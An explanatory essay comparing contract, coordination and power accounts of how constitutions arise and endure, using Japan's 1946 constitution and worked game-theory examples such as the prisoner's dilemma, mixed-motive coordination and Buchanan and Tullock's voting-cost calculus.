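# Contract, Coordination or Power: Three Accounts of How Constitutions Arise

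## What has to be explained, and the games used to explain it

A constitution is the set of rules that create, empower and limit a government, whether or not they are written in a single document. Social scientists have three main explanations of why a society ends up with the constitution it has. Its founders may have agreed to it because each expected to gain. People may have settled on it as drivers settle on a side of the road, then kept it because changing it would be too hard. Or the stronger side may have imposed terms that favour itself. All three explanations use a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

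Japan's present constitution is a useful example. On 4 February 1946, five months after the country's surrender, Brigadier General Courtney Whitney ordered the staff of the Government Section, an office of the American-led occupation, to draft a new constitution in absolute secrecy. About two dozen people worked on it, according to Hayashi (2013), *Revisiting a Constitution Crafted ‘in a Week’*. They worked in eight committees under a steering committee and produced 92 articles (*GHQ Original Draft*, a commentary by the National Diet Library, Japan's parliamentary library). General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, had the text by the evening of 10 February. He approved it but told the drafters to remove a clause that barred any future amendment from limiting the freedoms the constitution guaranteed. The Japanese government received the draft on 13 February and in effect decided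 to accept it on the 22nd, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003).

The cabinet had written its own proposal, but Whitney rejected it because it barely changed the old constitution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Japan’s Postwar Constitution*. Japanese officials then reworked the American text, and both houses of parliament passed it with changes. Nuremberg Media's *Japans House of Representatives Adopts Post War Constitution* (2021) reports that the lower house approved it on 7 October by 342 votes to five. The new constitution took effect on 3 May 1947, and tens of millions of people have lived under it since. In November 2026, eighty years after its promulgation, Japan had still never amended it, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

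Why did Japan get those rules, and why did they hold once the soldiers had gone home?

### Four questions

Arguments about a case like Japan's 1946 constitution often go wrong because people are answering different questions. One person may be asking why Japan made a new constitution at all, while others ask why it included a renunciation of war and a long list of rights, why it is still in force, or whether Japanese citizens today have any moral duty to obey it.

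The reasons a country gets a new constitution can be quite different from the reasons for its content. Japan got a new constitution because it had lost a war. This is typical, since countries mostly write constitutions after a crisis such as a revolution, the end of colonial rule, a defeat or an economic collapse, as Galligan and Versteeg (2013) point out in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*. But the defeat does not explain the content, because the cabinet's cautious proposal came out of the same defeat. Explaining the content requires looking at who drafted the constitution and what they believed.

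Neither fact does much to explain why the constitution lasted. In Nigeria, British officials drafted and negotiated the independence constitution of 1960 and insisted on a bill of rights modelled on a European treaty. Within the decade that constitution had failed and the country was at civil war. So foreign authorship was followed by collapse in one country and by eighty years of stability in the other. Galligan and Versteeg conclude that where a constitution's standards come from has at most a marginal relation to its later success. That is a fair reading of the handful of cases, but there are too few to prove it.

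The constitutional scholar David Law (2013), in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, goes further and denies that the Americans imposed the Japanese constitution in any useful sense. He takes opinion surveys from the time to suggest that the public wanted serious change while its discredited leaders resisted it, so MacArthur went around the leaders to reach a willing public. On this view, popular support explains why the constitution lasted. But an amendment needs two-thirds of the lawmakers in each house and then a referendum, which would protect a text that people merely put up with as well as one they liked. According to *Legislative Process*, an account of how the text passed, those who think the constitution was forced on Japan doubt how much the approval of 1946 meant, because the occupation restricted what people could say in public. The surveys help Law answer that objection more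 than the constitution's long life, which is not enough on its own.

Consent is actual agreement to accept a set of rules as binding. Acquiescence is going along with rules, whether or not one approves of them, because resisting or replacing them would be worse than living under them. A population can acquiesce for generations without anyone having consented, so an observer cannot tell from obedience alone whether people consent or acquiesce.

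Galligan and Versteeg treat the moral question of whether citizens ought to obey as wholly separate from acquiescence, and the three explanations mostly do not address it. The exception is the contract tradition, some of whose members have argued that citizens have a duty to obey because they supposedly consented. The political theorist Russell Hardin (2014), in *Social Yes; Contract No*, thinks this argument rests on a loose metaphor. He sides with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that actual citizens do not believe their obligations depend on their having agreed to the social order. If Hume is right, a fully successful explanation of why people obey can still leave open whether they ought to.

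Some scholars would drop the question of origins. They argue that institutions outlive the people and quarrels that produced them, so the long run is what matters. In *Making Constitutions*, a study of Latin America, Negretto replies that there may be no long run to study where politicians rewrite the rules every few years. In such countries, the effects of the last constitution also shape what people want from the next one, so the questions of origin, content and endurance are linked, though distinct.

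### The text and the working system

A second confusion is over what lasts, a constitution's text or the practice under it. Article 9 of the Japanese constitution forbids the country to keep an army, a navy, an air force or any other "war potential", yet Japan has land, sea and air forces, which it calls the Self-Defense Forces. Voters broadly support the current build-up of those forces but do not share the ruling party's wish to amend the article. *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) treats this combination as a paradox.

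Law distinguishes the "large-C" constitution, the document that carries the name, from the "small-c" constitution, the rules, practices and understandings, written or not, by which a state actually operates. Japan's large-C constitution has not changed, but its small-c constitution has changed a good deal, because courts and officials reinterpreted some provisions, left others unenforced, and let still others become what Law calls "zombie" provisions, which everyone formally respects but which no longer have any effect. The text survived partly because the people running the country did not need to change it to change how they governed. Britain, by contrast, has a working small-c constitution but no single large-C document.

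Constitutional texts still affect what people do. Negretto notes that elected presidents who want to stay past their term, even popular ones, usually try to get the constitution changed first, because openly breaking an explicit rule hurts them politically. A text also helps people know which of several possible practices everyone else will follow, and the games start from this function.

### Three kinds of game

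A game, in this sense, has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. It need not be a good outcome, or one that anybody likes.

Suppose two clans share a valley, and each can either raid the other's herds or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, the raider gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each clan does better by raiding whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other raids. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to raid, which leaves each with 1 when each could have had 3.

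This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the name to a story about prison sentences that the mathematician Albert Tucker told an audience of psychologists to explain an experiment Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had run in 1950. A promise to hold back does not solve the clans' problem, since each still gains by breaking it. If the clans expect to meet year after year, fear of retaliation may make them keep the promise. Otherwise they need someone to punish whoever breaks it. Ordinary contracts have an enforcer, usually the state. Hardin's central complaint about the contract account is that a constitution has no enforcer outside it.

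Pure coordination is a much easier situation. Two drivers approach each other on a road. If both keep left or both keep right, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, each gets 0. These are the payoffs in the philosopher David Lewis's basic game, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it. Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* is the source of most later work on the subject. The game has two equilibria, and the drivers don't care which one they end up in. Neither is tempted to cheat, because if one driver alone switches sides, both get 0.

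A situation like this, in which each party wants to do what the others do and more than one common course is possible, is a coordination problem. A convention is a stable solution to such a problem, which people follow because they expect others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on convention, notes that driving on the right in the United States is a convention, while eating and sleeping are not, although everyone does them. Drivers there could just as well have settled on the left.

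People are rarely so indifferent between constitutions. Usually they want to coordinate but disagree about which rules to coordinate on. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) gives the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, one of whom would rather play Dungeons and Dragons and the other see an arthouse film. Each would rather join the other's activity than do their own alone. Game theorists call this mixed-motive coordination. The disagreement is a distributional conflict, meaning one over which of several workable rules to adopt when each benefits different people.

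### Constitution X or constitution Y

Suppose two groups, A and B, have to share a government. Constitution X hands out seats in parliament by population, which suits A, the larger group. Constitution Y gives each group the same number of seats, which suits B. Either would work, but if the groups don't agree on one, there is no functioning government and both get nothing.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
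|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

When X is in force, B prefers Y, but if B alone starts acting as though Y were the constitution, its payoff drops from 2 to 0, so B keeps to X. A has no reason to switch. If Y is in force, the same holds with the names reversed, so both constitutions are equilibria. Each is self-enforcing, which means that the parties' own incentives keep it in force without an outside enforcer. The agreement among the clans in their valley, by contrast, would fall apart without one.

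Whether B moves from X to Y depends on how likely it thinks A is to move too. Let *p* be B's estimate of that probability. Moving gives B an average payoff of 3*p* and staying gives it 2(1 − *p*), so B does better by moving only if *p* is above 0.4. A prefers X, so by a similar calculation it would move only if it thought the probability of B moving was above 0.6. As long as neither side gets evidence that the other will move, X stays in place, however much B dislikes it.

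The game in the table has a third equilibrium, in which each group chooses at random and picks its own favourite three times out of five. The groups then choose the same constitution only 48 per cent of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get under the other group's favourite.

The table gives no reason to favour X over Y. The payoffs add up to 5 under either constitution, and swapping the names of both the groups and the constitutions produces the same table. Any argument from these numbers for X is therefore an equally good argument for Y, so the choice between them has to depend on something outside the table.

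One candidate is the breakdown value, which is what a party would get if no agreement were reached. Here it is 0 for both groups. If A had its own army and revenue and would get 1 on its own, both constitutions would still be stable, since A would rather have 2 under Y than 1 alone. But A could now hold out more easily than B. If A would get 2.5 on its own, Y would no longer be stable, because A would do better by walking away, and X would be the only equilibrium.

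The table also simplifies real cases by giving everyone a move. In February 1946, most Japanese people had none and did not know that the Americans were drafting a constitution.

The three accounts differ on how the groups settle on one constitution. Contract theorists hold that the groups bargain until they reach terms that both consent to and that leave both better off. A might, for example, give B some guarantee in return for X. Hardin holds that expectations decide it. The constitution that most people come to think the others will follow takes hold, and those who wanted the other acquiesce because moving everyone again would be too hard. The political scientists Jack Knight and Terry Moe hold that power decides it, because the side that would lose less if they failed to agree, or that can keep the other out of the choice altogether, gets the constitution it prefers.

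## Constitutions as contracts

The most natural explanation of how two groups come to share a constitution is that they talked until they agreed. Some writers mean this as a claim about history. Others use an imagined agreement to judge whether rules are fair, and a few economists have asked what rules self-interested people would choose by bargaining. An objection that refutes one of these ideas may not affect the others.

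### Agreement as a fact

The English philosopher John Locke took consent literally. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he starts from free and equal people who have duties to one another, chiefly not to do serious harm, but no right to give one another orders. They have good reasons to set up a government, because they lack impartial judges, are biased in their own cases, and may be too weak to punish those who harm them. But *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich 2014) explains that, for Locke, each person must also actually agree. Nobody may force those who refuse into the political community, even for their own benefit. A majority can bind the rest only if every member agreed beforehand to follow majorities.

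Locke also held that a father's promise cannot bind his son, so he had to explain why people born after the founding are bound by a country's laws. He answered that people tacitly consent to those laws for as long as they own land in the country or are merely present there, which makes sense only if they can leave.

Hume's essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) attacked both the historical claim that governments began by contract and the idea of tacit consent. Almost every government on record, he wrote, began in conquest or usurpation. He also denied that staying in a country shows consent, since a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the captain only by jumping into the sea. He accepted that the first governments probably needed consent,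 since people are nearly equal in bodily strength and no chief could have subdued a crowd alone. But he thought any such agreement was too old to explain the governments of his own day.

Chwaszcza (2013), in *Hume and the Social Contract*, treats a further objection of Hume's as the deeper one. An agreement binds only people who already accept that they should keep promises, so basing that duty on an agreement would be circular. Hume thought people ought to keep promises and obey governments because social life depends on both.

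Dietrich replies that Hume shows only that hardly any state meets Locke's standard, and that the standard may still be right. This is a fair defence of a moral theory, but if hardly any state meets the standard, consent cannot explain where most constitutions come from. It remains a plausible explanation where the parties are close to equal in strength, as Hume himself concedes. *Contractual Constitutions*, a study of what people in comparable positions could agree on, similarly considers groups that manage a common resource and hold roughly equal power.

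### An agreement nobody made

The American philosopher John Rawls revived the social contract in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) without making any claim about history. He asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own wealth, talents or place in society. Suppose the two groups choosing between constitutions X and Y had a third option, Z, which gives group A six and group B nothing. Z has the largest total, but people who chose it without knowing their group would risk getting nothing. Rawls argued that they would guard against the worst position, so they would reject Z. They would have no reason to prefer X to Y, since the worse-off group gets two under either.

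According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, the purpose of a social contract theory is to show that the members of a society have reason to endorse its basic rules and comply with them. Most philosophers in this tradition admit that the agreement never took place. The conquests Hume describes are therefore not evidence against Rawls's theory, and a constitution that matches Rawls's principles is not evidence that its founders reached it by agreement.

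The philosopher David Gauthier comes closer to real politics because he asks who could make such an agreement. *Constituting Democracy* (Gauthier 1989) imagines two castaways on a small, barren island who threaten each other's survival and can hope for no more than an uneasy truce. For Gauthier, a constitution is possible only among people who welcome one another as partners because each expects to gain from working with the rest. Enemies can become such partners. They may start with a truce, find each other useful, and come to see each other as what he calls civic friends. Gauthier is describing an ideal, but his condition also helps with explanation, since it gives a reason to look for real agreement where each side wants the other in the same state. The occupiers and the Japanese cabinet were hardly in that position in 1946.

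### Choosing the rules before the cards are dealt

The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wanted a theory in which self-interested people would still agree. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they ask which voting rule a person would choose for a group, knowing he would have to live with the group's decisions for years. Their central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, compares two costs.

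Take a town of 100 voters. If any one resident can order public works at everybody's expense, each resident should expect to pay for a great many things he does not want. The more votes a proposal needs, the less often this happens, and if it needs all 100 it never happens, because anyone can block it. But agreement also takes time and effort. One person can decide at once, while 51 people have to persuade each other. As the requirement gets close to 100, each remaining voter can hold out for a price, so the cost of deciding climbs steeply. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. These numbers are invented:

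| Votes needed out of 100 | Expected loss from being outvoted | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 67 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 80 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Here a two-thirds rule has the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that unanimity would be best if reaching a decision had no cost. *The Costs of Decision-Making* treats this cost as the only rational economic reason to accept anything less. A simple majority has no special standing in this theory, and the best rule depends on the subject. If the town is voting on whether to seize people's houses, the losses from being outvoted might be twice as large. The total cost is then 33 if 67 votes are required and 28 if 80 are required, so the stricter rule is better. This would help explain why many constitutions make it harder to change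 basic rights than to pass a budget.

The calculation so far is one person's, but a constitution needs everyone to reach a similar answer. Buchanan and Tullock argue that real uncertainty, rather than the imagined ignorance Rawls asks for, makes this possible. The rule will govern hundreds of votes on matters that nobody can foresee, so a resident cannot tell which votes he will win and cannot tailor the rule to suit himself. He has to treat the losses of the outvoted as possibly his own. Card players can agree on the rules of poker for the same reason, provided they do so before the deal. Everyone could therefore agree unanimously to a rule that does not require unanimity.

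Sometimes voters know in advance whether they will win. Suppose 60 of the 100 voters belong to one church and vote together on everything. They will never lose a majority vote, and their total cost under the 51-vote rule is only 5, so they will want that rule. The other 40 know they would lose every time, and will hold out for a threshold of at least 61. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their analysis has little relevance where fixed class, racial or religious groups vote as blocs and one of them already has the upper hand. This is a large exception, because the choice of constitution matters most in a divided society. In *Constitutional Catallaxy*, Wagner and Salter (2017) object more generally to comparing the choice of a constitution to a parlour game, because the comparison treats a society as closed, with the possible rules and the players' wants fixed in advance.

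Some evidence suggests that uncertainty matters in practice. The American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg argued in 2003, from cases in East Asia, that parties which fear losing power are more likely to want a court that can overrule the government. Stronger parties expect to win in the legislature and prefer fewer limits. Galligan and Versteeg give the example of Portugal in the mid-1970s, where no single party dominated and the divided parties found it easier to accept constitutional review. They also cite research on Hong Kong, whose colonial government adopted a bill of rights without facing any serious political threat, so the explanation does not work everywhere. Even where it does, the parties know who they are and which rivals they fear. They are protecting themselves against losing power, so they are much less impartial than people who agree on the rules of a game before it starts.

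### A contract that begins with force

Buchanan later worked out what a contract would look like between people of unequal strength. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), they begin in anarchy, where each person produces some goods, steals some from others and spends effort guarding what is left. Eventually nobody can gain by putting more effort into attack or defence, and Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. They could all do better by not fighting, so they agree to disarm. According to Econlib, the full contract also defines rights, limits the state that enforces them, and sets rules for deciding on other public goods.

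In Buchanan's example, person A has 10 units in anarchy and person B has 2. Disarmament saves them 10 units of wasted effort, which they split equally, so A has 15 and B has 7. A still has more than twice as much as B.

Buchanan did not claim that anyone signed a constitutional contract, and in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* he concedes that a promise may not morally bind the children of those who made it. He asks instead how people's present positions compare with the range of outcomes they would expect if everyone renegotiated the whole arrangement today. When many people's positions fall outside that range, he expects more lawbreaking. The community must then spend more on enforcement or change the terms.

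Suppose that years later A comes to think that he and B would do equally well in a new fight, with about six units each. A may then accept a move to 13 units for himself and nine for B, to protect the rest. Buchanan expects this kind of concession especially from people with large inherited property, since their wealth owes little to abilities that would help them in a struggle or a renegotiation. He adds that they may sincerely describe the concession as justice. The concession is only partial, because if the two started again from six each and split the same gain equally, each would have 11. In this example, the old constitution preserves some of A's advantage after he has lost the strength behind it.

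The terms can be much harsher than this. In *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan accepts that when one side is much stronger than the other, the agreement may be something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they could have held on to in anarchy. It still counts as a contract because both sides do better than before. *Exchanges with and without the sword*, an article on Buchanan and slavery, proposes adding a right of exit to separate free exchanges from those made under threat. Hume's example of the sleeping passenger raises a similar problem, since the passenger also could not leave.

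On the question of who gets what, Buchanan's theory is hardly a rival to the view that constitutions come from power. A's 15 depends on the ten that A could hold by force. If A could have kept ten while driving B down to nothing, an equal split of the gain would have given A 16 and B six. Knight is close to Buchanan on this point, since he also derives unequal terms from unequal breakdown values. Buchanan differs more from Moe, who stresses that institutions can leave some people worse off than they would be with no institution. In Buchanan's theory the weaker side always gains, but the size of the gain depends on the starting point. B is five units better off than in an anarchy where A was robbing him, and perhaps no better off than if A had left him alone.

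### A bargain among a few

In his own contract theory, set out in "Constitutions as Contract, Constitutions as Charters" (2013), a chapter in Galligan and Versteeg's book, Ginsburg compares a constitution to a private contract. Americans, he told the Center on National Security, are used to thinking of it as "some kind of deep social contract". The parties to Ginsburg's contract are a handful of leaders, sometimes with a foreign power among them. These insiders create the constitution by agreeing to it. Everyone else is an outsider, who must live under it without having agreed, and Ginsburg expects the outsiders to acquiesce.

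This lets him use the tools economists apply to business contracts. The surplus is what the parties gain together by agreeing, and without one they have nothing to bargain over. The two clans in the valley would go from one each to three each, so their surplus is four.

A hold-up happens when one party commits itself first and the other then demands better terms. Suppose group B sends its fighters home in return for group A's promise of equal seats in an upper house. B can no longer go back to war easily, so it would get less than before if the deal collapsed, and A can reopen the terms. If B sees this coming, it may refuse to disarm, or insist on a rule that nobody can amend the constitution without its agreement, though such a rule helps only if A has some reason to respect it.

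Private information makes bargaining harder still. Each side knows better than the other how well it would do without a deal, and has a reason to exaggerate this. Talks can therefore drag on or fail even when an agreement would benefit everyone. Ginsburg suggests that parties with poor information may try to write a more complete agreement, covering more contingencies, or look for a third party to enforce it.

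The parties to a constitution often leave its terms incomplete. Galligan and Versteeg report that authoritarian, liberal and Islamist groups could not agree on major questions in Egypt's 1971 constitution, so the text left those questions open. Each group got enough to accept the text in the short term, and the authoritarians and liberals both hoped to be in power when the time came to settle the rest.

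Ginsburg also uses the comparison to explain why constitutions look so alike. Drafters copy existing provisions, as lawyers copy standard clauses, to save the effort of negotiating new ones. About 60 per cent of the provisions in Romania's 1848 constitution came from the French one. Galligan and Versteeg doubt that saving effort is the main reason, since countries also copy to win foreign approval or investment, or because an outside power insists. South Sudan's interim constitution of 2011 suggests that bargaining matters most for the structure of government. Local leaders fought hard over it, and created a second legislative chamber that would provide jobs for themselves and their allies, but they readily accepted a bill of rights that foreign experts had written.

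The theory works best in cases like Portugal's, where no party could write the constitution alone. It can also cover Japan, with MacArthur's staff and the cabinet as the parties. But MacArthur's staff wrote the draft and had an occupying army behind them, so calling the result a contract adds little beyond identifying who was involved.

### Hardin's three objections

One of Hardin's objections to comparing constitutions to contracts is that a constitution has no real parties, because most of the people who live under it never agreed to it. Ginsburg replies that the insiders did agree, and for the outsiders he relies on Hardin's own account of acquiescence. This is a good reply for the insiders, but it means that Hardin's account, rather than a contract, explains why most of the population goes along with the constitution.

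Hardin also objects that a contract normally ends once both sides have done what they promised, while a constitution has no end date. This is the weakest of the three objections. Ginsburg's title pairs contracts with charters, and a company's charter sets up an organisation that can outlive its founders. Parties to long contracts also renegotiate as circumstances change, much as politicians amend constitutions. And only half of constitutions last more than nine years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009), while many commercial leases run longer than that.

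The lack of an enforcer is a more serious problem. Buchanan himself points out in *Beyond Pragmatism* that people under a constitution, like the clans, each gain by breaking the rules while others keep them, so the contract needs some means of enforcement. In his theory the state enforces it, but a constitution also has to control the state, and there is no higher state to make it comply. Buchanan thought enforcement could fail even without a tyrant, because the state may become unwilling to protect a division of rights that no longer matches people's real strength.

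Ginsburg can answer that private contracts often have no effective enforcer either. Firms keep many agreements because they want to do business again or protect their reputations, and modern contract theory covers such self-enforcing agreements. In a separate paper on written constitutions, Ginsburg says it may overstate the case to claim that a text constrains rulers only when it reflects understandings that already constrain them.

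However, if each side keeps to the constitution only because of what it expects the others to do, the contract may explain how the founders arrived at the terms, but those expectations explain why the terms hold. This is close to Hardin's view. He adds that a person who defies the existing rules usually ends up worse off even if nobody sets out to punish him.

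## Constitutions as coordination: Russell Hardin

Hardin thought constitutions hold in much the same way as a convention of driving on the right. Drivers don't need police to make them follow it, because driving on the left would put them in the path of oncoming traffic. He developed this idea in *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999), in his chapter "Why a Constitution?" in Galligan and Versteeg's edited book, and in "Social Yes; Contract No".

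Much of Hardin's earlier work was on the prisoner's dilemma. *Interview with Russell Hardin* (Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, 2013) reports that by 2012 he had come to think coordination far more important than exchange. This change let him ask how a constitution lasts without having to look for an enforcer.

### From one act to a lasting convention

Hardin argues in the 1999 book that constitutional government works only where the important power groups, those that could wreck a new government, can coordinate to their mutual advantage. The advantage need not be equal or reach everyone. Each of those groups needs only to prefer sharing a government on these terms to having none, as A and B both would under constitution X or constitution Y.

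Hardin calls adopting a constitution "a massive act of coordination". Judges, soldiers, tax collectors, provincial governors and voters all have to start following the same rules at about the same time. Each of them needs a reason to think that the others will follow the rules, and this matters more than whether they voted for the text or a general handed it to them.

If the rules hold for a while, conventions form around them. Parties organise to win the kind of election the constitution provides for, lawyers learn its procedures, and firms sign contracts that only its courts will enforce. They all then have a stake in the rules that they did not have at the founding, and each expects the others to keep following them.

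Suppose a provincial governor loses an election and announces that, on his reading, the constitution lets him stay. If everyone else keeps to the usual reading, the treasury pays his successor, the courts accept his successor's signature, and the police follow his successor's orders. The governor can go on issuing orders, but nobody carries them out, and this happens without anyone having to set out to punish him. Hardin thinks people who go against a convention suffer consequences like these "more or less automatically".

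Changing the rules is harder still, because everyone has to move to the new ones together. One of Hardin's examples was the Electoral College, the body through which Americans choose their president. He told Buarque and Lattman-Weltman that it was "really dumb", since the candidate with fewer votes can win, and that no country writing a constitution today would repeat the mistake. Yet the parties, the states and the campaigns have all adapted to it. The amendment rule may also help preserve it, since three-quarters of the states must approve a change and some states gain from the present system. But that rule is part of the same convention, because it binds only because everyone treats it as the way to change the other rules.

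Galligan and Versteeg give the example of Iceland, which long after independence largely kept the constitutional arrangements that Denmark had imposed on it. One contributor to their book calls such behaviour "constitutional laziness". Galligan and Versteeg suggest that politicians may instead be holding back because change is so difficult, though an outsider would find it hard to tell the two apart.

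In *Constitutional stability*, Ordeshook thinks that Hardin's approach explains how constitutions become self-enforcing more satisfactorily than the contract approach does. On that narrow question, he seems right. Hardin has to explain only why each person expects the others to keep following the constitution, and they expect this mostly because the others have followed it so far.

### Officials and everyone else

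Hardin distinguishes between officials, who have a convention of governing by the constitution's rules, and the population, which has a convention of acquiescing. He writes that this gives government "its power (not its right) to rule".

Either convention can fail while the other holds. After a conquest, the ministries may be able to govern while the people refuse to go along with a system they find repugnant. Elsewhere the people may be willing, but the officials are too corrupt or too divided to govern them. Galligan and Versteeg call a government effective only when it has both capable institutions and a population that acquiesces. They add that people acquiesce in the system as a whole, not in each law separately. This helps to explain why people stay quiet when a particular law hurts them.

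Hardin saw acquiescence as passive. The party that wins an election will govern whether or not the losers agree. He compared citizens to modern shareholders, who get an occasional cheque and have no idea what the company is doing. In his view, the about 40 per cent of Americans who do not vote in an election year acquiesce in whatever the voters decide. Wagner and Salter put more weight on the antagonism between groups that can persist even when people acquiesce.

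The idea goes back to Hume's essay "Of the First Principles of Government". Hume was surprised at how easily the few govern the many, since the many are always stronger. He concluded that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". The most important opinion was people's sense that they gain from having a government, though beliefs about who has a right to power and to property also counted. Even tyrants depended on opinion. Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion.

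Like Hardin's officials, each guard obeys because he expects the rest to obey. As long as the guards do, any subject who resists alone faces all of them, so the subjects acquiesce too. The political scientist Barry Weingast later modelled how subjects in this position might manage to act together.

### Why B keeps to X

In the game with constitutions X and Y, group B gets 2 under X and would get 3 under Y. It should move to Y only if it thinks there is a better than 40 per cent chance that group A will move too. On Hardin's theory, B's estimate of that chance should fall the longer X lasts.

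Suppose B at first has no idea what A will do and puts the chance of a switch at one in two. Each year that A keeps to X makes a switch look less likely. A simple rule puts the chance at one in *n* + 2 after *n* such years. The last column of the table shows how much Y would have to be worth to B before moving alone became a good bet.

| Years A has kept to X | Chance that A switches, as B sees it | B's average payoff from moving | B's average payoff from staying | What Y must be worth to B |
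|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | more than 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 1.0 | 1.33 | more than 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 0.25 | 1.83 | more than 22 |
| 50 | 1 in 52 | 0.06 | 1.96 | more than 102 |

At the start B would take the chance. A year later it would not, although it still wants Y just as much. After 50 years Y would have to be worth more than fifty times what B gets under X for B to take it. The numbers depend on the rule for revising the guess, but the pattern is similar under any rule by which people expect others to keep doing what they have been doing.

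The table also treats B as one person, but in practice B may be a million people, each of whom has to guess what the others will do before worrying about A. So B's members may dislike X for generations and still, in Hardin's terms, do better by acquiescing than by trying to change it.

### The charge of emptiness

If Y had come first, the same calculation would explain why A puts up with Y. Ginsburg therefore complains that coordination theory does not explain what constitutions contain, and Hardin accepted that the theory identifies "no best constitution".

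Galligan and Versteeg reply that the need for a capable government and a population that acquiesces already rules out many constitutions. In a society with deep ethnic divisions, a constitution that does nothing about them will fail. One that limits the government too much may leave it unable to act. They think this was a danger in Central and Eastern Europe after 1989, because people there remembered what a small, unchecked executive had done and wanted to divide and limit power. They also judged in 2013 that Afghanistan's constitution was bound to fail to provide effective government, because its promises were so far removed from the country's actual divisions. The Taliban overthrew that government in 2021.

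This is good advice for people drafting a constitution, but it only half succeeds as a reply to Ginsburg. It rules out unworkable constitutions but not X or Y, the two that A and B are fighting over. To explain why X won, one has to find out who moved first, whose announcement people believed, or who could hold out. Hardin gives reasons of this sort in his histories of 1689 and 1787, but they come from the history rather than from his theory.

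### Repressive regimes as successes

Critics also object that the Soviet Union, the Taliban's Afghanistan and present-day Belarus would count as successes by Hardin's measure, provided that their officials could govern and the people acquiesced. Galligan and Versteeg accept this but do not think it matters, since an unappealing system of government is still a system of government. This seems right as a point about explanation, because a theory that could account only for the survival of good governments would miss much of history. But it also means that a constitution's stability is not evidence of its merit. If a constitution denied women the vote and worked, the difficulty of coordinating on a new arrangement would protect that rule along with the rest.

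A police state raises a more awkward problem for Hardin. He says that people who defy the rules end up worse off without anyone having to punish them, but a police state plainly does punish them. If people went on obeying after the arrests stopped, Hardin's mechanism would explain their obedience; otherwise, force had been producing it.

Hardin could answer with Hume's remark about the guards. The police obey the ruler because each officer expects the others to, so even here a convention holds the regime up. This is fair, but it rests the regime almost entirely on the officials' convention and makes the population's acquiescence little more than a result of it. Hume's remark would also not apply to a ruler who needed no guards.

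### Barry's objection

Brian Barry, a British political theorist who had edited the journal *Ethics* with Hardin, thought that Hardin had misread Hume. In *David Hume as a Social Theorist* (2010), he argues that Hume's conventions about property and promises solve prisoner's dilemmas. Everyone is better off if all respect property, but each person does better still by stealing while the others refrain. Small societies can maintain this cooperation without a state, but larger ones need one, and on this point Barry thinks Hume owed a good deal to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

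In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he does not do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each will try to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Hume credits governments with getting such things done, including building bridges, harbours, ramparts and fleets. Barry also points out that in the *Treatise* people set up their first government by meeting, choosing magistrates and promising to obey them. He concludes that Hardin is simply wrong to say that, for Hume, government arises from convention and slow evolution.

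Lewis, Hardin and Barry disagreed about Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without having promised anything. Lewis counted this as a convention only because the rowers have to match their strokes. Hardin thought that once the men had decided to row, they could hardly avoid keeping time, so there was no real coordination convention. Barry thought it was enough for Hume that they agreed to row. The dispute extends beyond Hardin because Lewis also claimed to follow Hume's account of government (Amadae 2011).

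Barry seems to have the better of the argument about where Hume thought the first governments came from. But Hardin could be wrong about Hume and still be right about constitutions, and the two kinds of game are closer than the dispute suggests. Take the two clans in the valley, who get 3 each in a year when both hold back and 1 each when both raid, while a lone raider gets 4 and his victim 0. Suppose that there is always a 90 per cent chance that they will face each other again the next year, so that they can expect ten years in all. Each clan either raids every year or reciprocates, which means holding back until the other raids and raiding ever after. These are the totals they can expect:

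| | Clan 2 reciprocates | Clan 2 always raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Clan 1 reciprocates** | each gets 30 | Clan 1 gets 9, Clan 2 gets 13 |
| **Clan 1 always raids** | Clan 1 gets 13, Clan 2 gets 9 | each gets 10 |

Each clan does best to reciprocate if the other does, and to raid if the other raids. The yearly prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which each clan mainly needs confidence that the other will reciprocate.

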